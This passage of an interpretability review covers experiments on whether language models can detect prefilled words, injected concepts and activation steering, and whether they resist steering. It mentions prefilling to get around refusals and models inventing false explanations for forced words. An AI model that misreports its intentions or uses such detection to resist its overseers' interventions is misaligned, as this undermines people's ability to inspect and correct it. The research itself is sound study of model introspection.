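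The new wording alone does not show whether the model's judgement changed. The vector may only promote the vocabulary of safety warnings, or it may make the model treat a question about itself as dangerous, so that it still refuses, but for a new reason. The inverted question could help separate these cases. A model that now sees the question as dangerous should answer "Certainly" when asked whether it could cause harm, while one with only a new vocabulary should still answer "No".

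## Tests that ask the model whether it meant its words

A researcher can also ask a model whether it meant what it wrote, but the answer is only more text, so it needs an outside check. Lindsey counts a model's description of its own state as introspective only if it meets four conditions. The description must be accurate. It must depend on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. This dependence must run through the model's internal states and not through words it has already written, since any reader could draw conclusions from those. The model must also represent the fact that it is in this state, and not merely act on it. If someone adds a vector for love and asks the model what it is thinking about, the model may merely act on the state, writing "I am thinking about" because such answers usually begin that way, and then "love" because the vector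 promotes the word.

A yes-or-no question about intent avoids part of this problem, since there is no obvious reason for a vector for love to promote "yes".

### A forced word and an injected concept

Lindsey gave Claude models a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and asked which word it brought to mind. He prefilled the model's reply with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The models typically called it an accident. The situation is not entirely new to them, because users sometimes prefill replies to get around refusals and developers train models to resist this.

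A model could reach this verdict by rereading the sentence and working out what it would have said, or by using the states it computed before the word appeared, which are still in the cache. Lindsey tested whether the cached states matter by changing them with *concept injection*, which means adding the vector of a known concept to a model's activations to see what it does or reports. To get the vector for bread, he took the state just before the model answers "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average state for 100 other words. He added the vector only at the tokens of the sentence, which left the text of the conversation unchanged.

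Injecting the matching concept made Claude Opus 4.1 less likely to disavow the forced word and more likely to say it had meant the word. Lindsey tested 50 random sentence-word pairs at many layers and five injection strengths, and another Claude model judged the answers. The matching concept reduced disavowals more than an unrelated word's concept did, so the disturbance alone does not explain the effect. Injecting the matching concept after the forced word, at the tokens of the question, did not have a similar effect. People who think steering changes intent predict this pattern.

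Lindsey plots the effect sizes but does not give numbers. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drops in disavowal, and many other Claude models showed smaller ones. For this comparison, he took each model's largest drop across all combinations of layer and strength. With 50 trials per combination, the largest of many drops can exceed zero by chance, so small effects in the other models mean little.

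The injection worked best slightly more than halfway up the network. It did not work about two thirds of the way up, although that layer worked best in Lindsey's other experiments on Opus 4.1. In one of these, he made the same request and injected a concept at the same tokens, but let the model answer. With the injection at the two-thirds layer, the model could name the concept and still copy the sentence when asked. So an injection there could lead the model to say "bread" by itself, but it did not lead the model to accept a "bread" that someone else had supplied. Whether the model accepts a forced word therefore seems to depend on something other than the word it would have chosen.

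### Whether the injected state is a plan

Lindsey suggests that some attention heads may compare the word in the reply with what the model had predicted at earlier positions. If so, the injected vector would look like a plan to say "bread", which the forced word would match.

A simpler explanation is that the injection may change how the model interprets the sentence. The model had to name a word that the sentence brought to mind. If the injection makes it represent the clock sentence as related to bread, then "bread" is a sensible answer, and the model can accept it without any stored plan to say it. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence, but a model may copy the words correctly and still interpret them differently. His experiment gives good evidence that the verdict depends on states from before the forced word, but it doesn't show whether those states represent a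 coming reply or only the meaning of the sentence.

In either case, the injected state did not cause the word, because Lindsey would have inserted "bread" with or without the vector. The state was therefore not a plan for this word, and a model's claim to have meant it is false. A claim that the model's earlier states pointed towards bread may still be true.

The models also invented reasons. In the "bread" example, Opus 4.1 made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind, then backed away from it because it sounded bizarre. In another example, the model gave a plausible explanation and stood by it. Neither explanation can be correct, because the word was there before the model gave any reason for it. By Davidson's causal standard, even a sensible explanation of this kind is not evidence of intent.

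People do something similar. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2005 study by Petter Johansson and colleagues in which participants chose between two photographs of faces. The experimenters then showed them the one they had not chosen. Many did not notice the switch, and some gave reasons for a choice they had never made.

### Swapping the stored request

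Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced part of a model's cache, which changed its verdict on whether researchers had written the beginning of its answer. They told the model, Llama 3.1 70B, that there was a 50% chance of this. The model had to answer a question, look for signs of prefilling, and end with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

The questions were the open and specific requests from their entropy experiment, such as those about a food and about haggis, paired so that both had the same number of tokens. Asvin G. and Lindsey ran the model on the open request, then replaced the cached keys and values at the user's message with those from the specific request. The visible text did not change. They used the swap in two ways:

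| | Causing a false alarm | Removing a true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Visible request | think of a food | think of a food |
| Answer | the model's own choice, such as pizza | begins with a prefilled "Haggis is" |
| Verdict before the swap | not prefilled | prefilled |
| Cached request after the swap | describe haggis | describe haggis |
| Result | false alarms in 8 of 8 domains | alarm suppressed in 5 of 5 domains |

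The test on true alarms used the five domains in which short prefills reliably triggered detection. Before the swap, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. Afterwards, the probability was below 0.01 in four domains and 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements. The count of false alarms uses a looser standard, since it includes every domain in which the swap worked from at least one starting point. When the swap began with the first word of the answer, it worked in five of the eight domains.

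The verdict still changed when the swap began only after the model had finished its answer and was about to analyse it, which left the states computed during writing untouched. The model therefore seems to compare the answer with the cached request when it gives its verdict, rather than rely on a record made during writing of which words were its own.

Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the cached states at the user's message as containing the model's intention, such as its choice of topic, but those states also contain the request. After the swap, the model has in effect received a request to describe haggis, so an answer about pizza does not fit. A person who found such an answer under their own name might also suspect tampering. The swap therefore shows that the verdict depends on cached states, but not that these states hold a plan in addition to the request. A stronger test would swap only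 the representation of the chosen topic, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the planned rhyme, and leave the rest of the request unchanged.

The model's explanations are no more reliable here than in Lindsey's experiment, and a correct verdict can come with a reason that had little to do with it. In one transcript, Llama, which had been told to look for changes in style, correctly reported a prefill and explained that the first sentence seemed "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". But when the swap comes after the answer, the answer's style is the same with or without the swap, so style cannot explain why the verdict changes.

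### A reaction that the verdict does not depend on

As described earlier, an opening that conflicts with the topic an instruction-tuned model would have chosen raises the entropy of the model's later predictions, even when nobody asks about tampering. Asvin G. and Lindsey traced changes in entropy partly to directions in the residual stream that represent how surprising the latest token was. A model asked whether it meant the opening might plausibly base its answer on the same signal.

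To test this, they computed the output of each attention layer twice, once with the original cache and once with the swapped one. They then split the difference d into two parts:

d = Πd + (d − Πd)

Π keeps only the part of d that lies along the directions for surprise and entropy. Adding Πd alone left the verdict as it was before the swap, while adding only the remainder reproduced the full effect. The information that changes the verdict therefore reaches the later positions along other directions. Feed-forward blocks could still convert some of it into a surprise signal afterwards, so the experiment rules out only direct transfer along the surprise and entropy directions.

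A forced opening may make a model less certain without leading it to report a prefill. A researcher who measures only the model's uncertainty or only its reports can therefore miss an effect on the other.

### What models can tell from the text alone

A model's verdict can also rest on something other than cached states. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested newer models with harmless choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text favouring the other option into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier reply, and asked the model whether someone else had written any of its previous text.

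Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9 to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned text it had written. With the most helpful prompt, it recognised 95% of the insertions into its reasoning. With the standard question, though, it usually accepted arguments for an option it had consistently rejected. When this model disowned a text, that was strong evidence that someone else had written it, but it accepted so many insertions that acceptance was only weak evidence that it had meant the text.

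Wang and colleagues also found that the verdicts depend on cues that an outside reader could use. Anthropic's models recognised inserted reasoning much more often when another model had rephrased it, and recognition fell when the inserted text imitated the tested model's own answers. On records of programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini models were more likely to claim the work as their own if it had succeeded. In one set of records, the software had accidentally added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a clue, and its answers changed when the researchers removed them.

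A model that relies on such cues may give the right verdict, but it does not meet Lindsey's condition that the influence must be internal. The main advantage of injecting a concept or swapping the cache is that the text is identical with and without the edit, so no difference in style can explain a difference in the verdict.

### Noticing that something is unusual

An internal influence may still be much simpler than awareness of an intention. In another experiment, Lindsey told models that he might inject a thought and asked whether they detected one. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 correctly reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It reported no injections in 100 trials without one.

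In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated this with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers, 74.8% were "apple". The wrong answers tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whereas partial access to the injected concept should have produced words that resembled it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models notice something unusual and then guess what it is, much as people, according to Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), make up explanations of their own behaviour.

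Some of the apparent detection also came from Qwen's tendency to agree. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. At one of the better layers for detection, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injections more often than that at the same layer, so the tendency to agree doesn't explain the whole effect.

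Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that these reports come from detecting anomalies in general. They added trials that pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt alone, without editing its activations. The four open models they tested often reported an injection in these trials too, even when the instructions explained the difference between prompting and injection. But not every oddity in the text causes a false report. When Lederman and Mahowald made their two models begin the conversation with "Bread" instead of "Ok", neither reported an injection unless there was one.

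This objection applies less to the prefill test, because a general alarm would not distinguish a matching concept from an unrelated one. But a measure of how well a word fits its context would distinguish them. "Bread" is an odd reply to a sentence about a clock, but less odd once the model's states represent bread. A model's denial that it meant a word may therefore reflect only the word's poor fit. Singh and colleagues point out that even a simple rule could produce accurate reports. A program that reports tampering whenever a state vector is unusually long would detect many edits without representing its own states in any interesting sense.

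### Denials that hide a signal

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues looked for signs that a model can detect an injected concept even when it answers "no". They injected one of nine concepts into the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked the model about an injection, so the concept could affect the answer only through the cache. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one, so the output showed almost no sign of detection.

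They then read early predictions from the lower layers, as DoLa does. After an injection, the probability of "yes" began to rise around layer 48 of 64. It peaked around layers 58 to 62, sometimes close to 100%, and then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

Changing the prompt made some of this signal appear in the output. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states through the cache and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose from 0.3% to 39.9% after an injection, but only from 0.2% to 0.8% without one.

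The injection hardly changed the model's answers to factual questions with a clear "yes" or "no", so it did not simply make the model agree with everything. Random vectors of the same length raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 points for concept vectors. But on questions the model tends to get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the change was as large as 25.8 points, so part of the effect may come from greater uncertainty.

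The internal states also carried information about which concept it was. When the model had to pick the concept from a shuffled, numbered list, its predictions at layer 62 carried 1.05 of a possible 3.17 bits about the right answer. It almost always recognised "programming" and almost never "bread". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that the concept may persist in the cache, where later layers can read it. The model could therefore produce this result without representing the fact that someone put the concept there.

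Lederman and Mahowald looked only at trials in which the model denied an injection, and found a similar signal in their larger models. In the middle layers, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, and the late layers then suppressed it. On ordinary questions with the answer "no", an injection lowered this ratio, so injections do not make "yes" more likely in general.

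Training that discourages such claims may contribute to the denials. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite an experiment by Macar and colleagues (2026) on Gemma 3 27B, in which removing directions associated with refusal raised reported detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. A denial can therefore mean that the model detected nothing, that later layers suppressed the signal, or that training made the model unlikely to report it.

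The wording of the question matters too. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked Qwen only whether some concept seemed particularly salient, it was right in 68 to 84% of cases, counting trials with and without an injection equally. It did best when the prompt also contained meaningless filler text. The document that had helped Qwen lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%. With this document in its prompt, Llama gave "yes" a 97% probability even without an injection.

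## Tests of whether the model returns to its original answer

A researcher can also watch what the model writes next without asking it a question. Suppose a model is about to criticise a film, and an operator makes it write "The film was good". If the model continues with "no, that's wrong, it was awful", some of its states must still have made criticism more likely, strongly enough to outweigh the effect of the word "good". If the operator is still steering the model, those states must have outweighed the steering too. This return to criticism is evidence that the model's original aim survived the intervention.

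A return to the original answer is weaker evidence that the model kept its aim when the prompt states that aim. If the user asked for a savage review, the model can recover the aim by attending to the request, so the text will not show whether the model kept the aim or formed it again.

### Why a missing return proves little

A model may fail to return even though it knows enough to do so. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. When the reply to "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" already began with "The answer is 3", the model stopped there. When the user's message contained the same sentence, the model corrected it. Tsui measures the gap as

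blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Across 14 open models without special training in step-by-step reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In commonly used chat datasets, the median example contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however", while in two large datasets written by reasoning models the medians are 30 and 170. A model that continues from a forced answer may therefore still favor its original answer but not have learned to start a correction.

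In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine reasoning models partway through problems that all nine could solve, and inserted a wrong step, an invented fact, random characters or the start of an unrelated train of thought. The models still reached the right answer in most cases, often after phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". Paraphrasing the reasoning so far, without changing its content, made such phrases rarer and lowered accuracy.

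A model can also return to its original answer without saying so. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives an example of an arithmetic problem about apples, in which it changes "buys 3 more" to "buys 7 more" and the total from 8 to 12. The model may object to the change, continue with 12, or write 8 in the next line without comment. Counting only objections would miss the last case.

### Restarts while the steering continues

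McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, tested whether models return to their original answer while they are still being steered. They asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, and steered each reply towards an unrelated topic. They did this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, each with its own direction. They added one feature's direction to the residual stream at every token of the reply, and chose the strength so that first attempts at an answer would score about 30 out of 100.

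Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the replies. It counted a new attempt only when the steered model explicitly started over, and it scored each attempt separately. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while the vector steered it towards body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. Steering still affected the second attempt, which contained a stray reference to a law of optics.

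Llama 3.3 70B started over in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies, and in 3.8% of replies the last attempt was better than the first. In the four smaller models, fewer than 1% of replies contained a successful restart. Without steering, the models never started over in 7,892 trials, so the steering must have caused the restarts, either directly or through the off-topic text it produced. The autoencoder does not seem to matter, since vectors built from Wikipedia article titles gave a rate of 3.6%. Restarts also depended on the strength of the steering, because weak steering left little to correct and strong steering reduced the replies to repetition.

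These figures leave out silent returns. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge meant to catch them, but it gave high scores to replies that had never left the topic or never really recovered, so they did not use its scores.

To find features that contribute to the restarts, they compared answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one, and picked 26 features whose activity differed. Setting all 26 to zero during steering lowered the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing random features with similar activity did not lower it (4.2%). The 26 features therefore contribute somewhat, but most successful restarts happened without them. It is unclear what they represent, because only about half were more active when the answer was off topic. On 20 new questions, removing them lowered the rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, a difference of only about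 three replies because each condition had fewer than 240.

Telling Llama 3.3 70B in the prompt to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic had a much larger effect. The share of replies with a restart rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, and the share with a successful restart rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of the restarts succeeded in either case, so the instruction made the model try more often but didn't make it better at recovering. The model could therefore have attempted a restart in many of the steered replies that lacked one.

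### The same off-topic text without steering

Models often reject text that others insert into their replies, so the off-topic text alone might be enough to cause a restart. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by prefilling an unsteered copy of Llama 3.3 70B with the openings of steered, off-topic replies and letting it continue. For comparison, they steered the model throughout its replies to the same questions.

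| Condition | Replies with a restart | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Steered throughout, no prefill | 2–3% | about 50% |
| Unsteered, first 500 characters prefilled | 7.0% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, first 1,100 characters | 13.5% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, first 1,500 characters | 11.3% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, first 2,000 characters | 11.9% | about 95% |

(The steered rate is below the earlier 7.4% because the test needed long off-topic openings, which excluded questions on which the model had corrected itself early.)

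The unsteered copy started over several times as often as the steered model, and its restarts nearly always worked. A restart is therefore not evidence that the model has detected the vector, since the copy had no vector and was only processing a question about probability followed by a paragraph about body positions.

McKenzie and colleagues did not test logit edits, but their experiment still allows a comparison of the two kinds of control. A logit edit that produced the same off-topic text and then stopped would have left the same cached states, so the prefilled copy can stand in for a model after logit-level control. On this reading, the model is still fairly able to return to the question after forced words, but under steering it returns less often and less successfully. This is what we would expect if steering changes something that forced words do not.

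However, the steering continued throughout the steered condition, whereas the prefill ended before the copy wrote its first word. The vector may have weakened the model's aim of answering the question, or it may have left that aim unchanged and only kept pushing each new word towards body positions. Turning the steering off at the point where the prefill ends, while keeping the altered cache, would distinguish between these possibilities.

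The model could also recover its original aim easily, because McKenzie and colleagues steered only the reply's tokens and left the stored question intact. The prefilled copy had not begun an answer of its own before the off-topic text, yet it "returned" to the question too. For both models, a restart shows that the request still influences the reply, but not that a plan formed before the intervention lasted through it.

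Between 86% and 93% of the copy's replies contained no restart. Nobody had edited this copy's states, so the missing restarts cannot mean that steering changed its aim.

### Staying on topic after the restart

After a steered model has written "Wait, I made a mistake!" and a sentence about probability, it might stay on topic only because it is continuing what it just wrote. Re-entry would then explain the whole recovery, and we would not need to assume that the model has an aim that resists the steering vector.

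McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 replies in which Llama 3.3 70B had recovered. For each one they compared three steered continuations and scored how relevant each was to the question:

| What came before the scored text | Average score |
|---|---|
| No on-topic opening | 8.7 |
| An on-topic opening from an unsteered run, as long as the text after the correction | 30.4 |
| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

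The borrowed opening raised the score by about 22 points, so on-topic text helps a model stay on topic under steering. The text that followed the model's own correction scored about 46 points above the baseline. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that continuing recent text explains roughly half of the recovery. They suggest that the rest may occur because the model's own correction is a better context than a generic opening, for example because the model explicitly rejects the earlier topic in it. They also suggest that correcting itself may engage internal mechanisms that keep the reply on topic, or that the model may use the disturbance to identify what to suppress.

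The 447 replies were all chosen because they were successful recoveries, which may explain part of the gap. The text after each correction had already scored well, while the continuations after the borrowed openings were not selected by score, and some of them would have failed by chance. A fairer test would cut each recovered reply just after the correction phrase, generate several new steered continuations and average their scores. Until someone does this, the remaining 24 points are weak evidence for active resistance.

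### Correction that needs no aim

A network can also counteract an edit without having a goal. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's later layers pull disturbed states back towards the kinds of states that ordinary text produces. They took states from real text, varied them in small steps, and measured how far apart neighbouring versions were after a few more layers. They found that each natural state sits in a *basin*, a region where the layers bring neighbouring states closer together than they do elsewhere. There was usually a barrier between two natural states, where the layers push neighbours apart. Artificial states with statistics similar to those of natural states gradually came to behave like them as they passed through the network.

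On this account, the effect of an edit fades from layer to layer if the state stays within its basin, and an observer could mistake this for the model defending its aim. If the edit pushes the state across a barrier into another basin, the same layers stabilise the new state. Finlayson and colleagues found one basin for refusing and one for complying in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Moving the state at a single token into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request.

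*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) gives a similarly passive explanation of "self-repair", in which removing part of a network changes the output less than expected. In the true-or-false task it examined, some later components normally counteract earlier ones. When a researcher removes the earlier component, the later one has less to counteract, so its output changes in a way that partly makes up for the loss, without the network having to detect the damage.

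Neither mechanism explains why a model would write a paragraph about body positions and then reject it, because by then the steering has succeeded. But basins might help explain why the model stays on topic afterwards, since on-topic text could place its states in a basin that a moderate vector no longer moves them out of. Nobody has tested this on the recovered replies.

### Detecting steering without resisting it

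If models recover because they detect the steering, training them to detect it should make them harder to steer. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report whether someone had injected a concept and to name it. They trained the models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named the concept in 71.2% of cases. It gave no false alarms when nothing had been injected.

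Detection rates alone can mislead. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that, in an untrained Llama 3.1 8B, injecting a concept made "yes" more likely by the same amount whether the question was about injected thoughts or about humans breathing underwater. But the trained models also named the right concept, which a general push towards "yes" can't explain, so they must have used information about the vector. They learned to detect a fairly specific set of vectors. One of them, Gemma 2 9B, correctly reported no injection for 94% of random vectors, and also missed nearly all concept vectors built by methods that gave very different directions from those in training.

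Fonseca Rivera and Africa then steered five of the models towards wrong answers to 150 factual questions. The table shows how often a model gave the wrong answer that the vector encoded, averaged over six steering strengths.

| Model | Before detection training | After detection training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 33.0% | 45.6% |
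| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.2% | 28.6% |

All five models became easier to steer after training, partly because strong steering had made the untrained models incoherent. An incoherent reply does not contain the intended wrong answer, but it is not evidence that the model kept to the right one either. At the highest strength, 55% of the replies from the untrained Qwen 2.5 32B were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

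The training itself also lowered Gemma's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 83% to 13%, and raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen 2.5 32B complied with, before any steering, from 1% to 23%. Fonseca Rivera and Africa did not include models given the same amount of training on an unrelated task, so their results cannot show that learning to detect steering made the models easier to steer. The results do show that a model can detect steering well without resisting it.

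Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that detecting steering and correcting course use different computations. In Gemma, the layers after the injection gradually turn many concept vectors towards one shared direction, which leads the model to report an injection. This process doesn't remove the vector's effect on the answer, and the training rewarded only the report. By contrast, the prefilled Llama corrected its course when there was no steering to detect.

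Training a model to correct itself did not make it much more resistant to steering either. McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on invented replies that wander off topic, admit the mistake and start again. With more of these examples, the model started over more often under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. They did not steer the model during this training, and they suggest that doing so might teach it to recover, not only to admit the mistake and start again.
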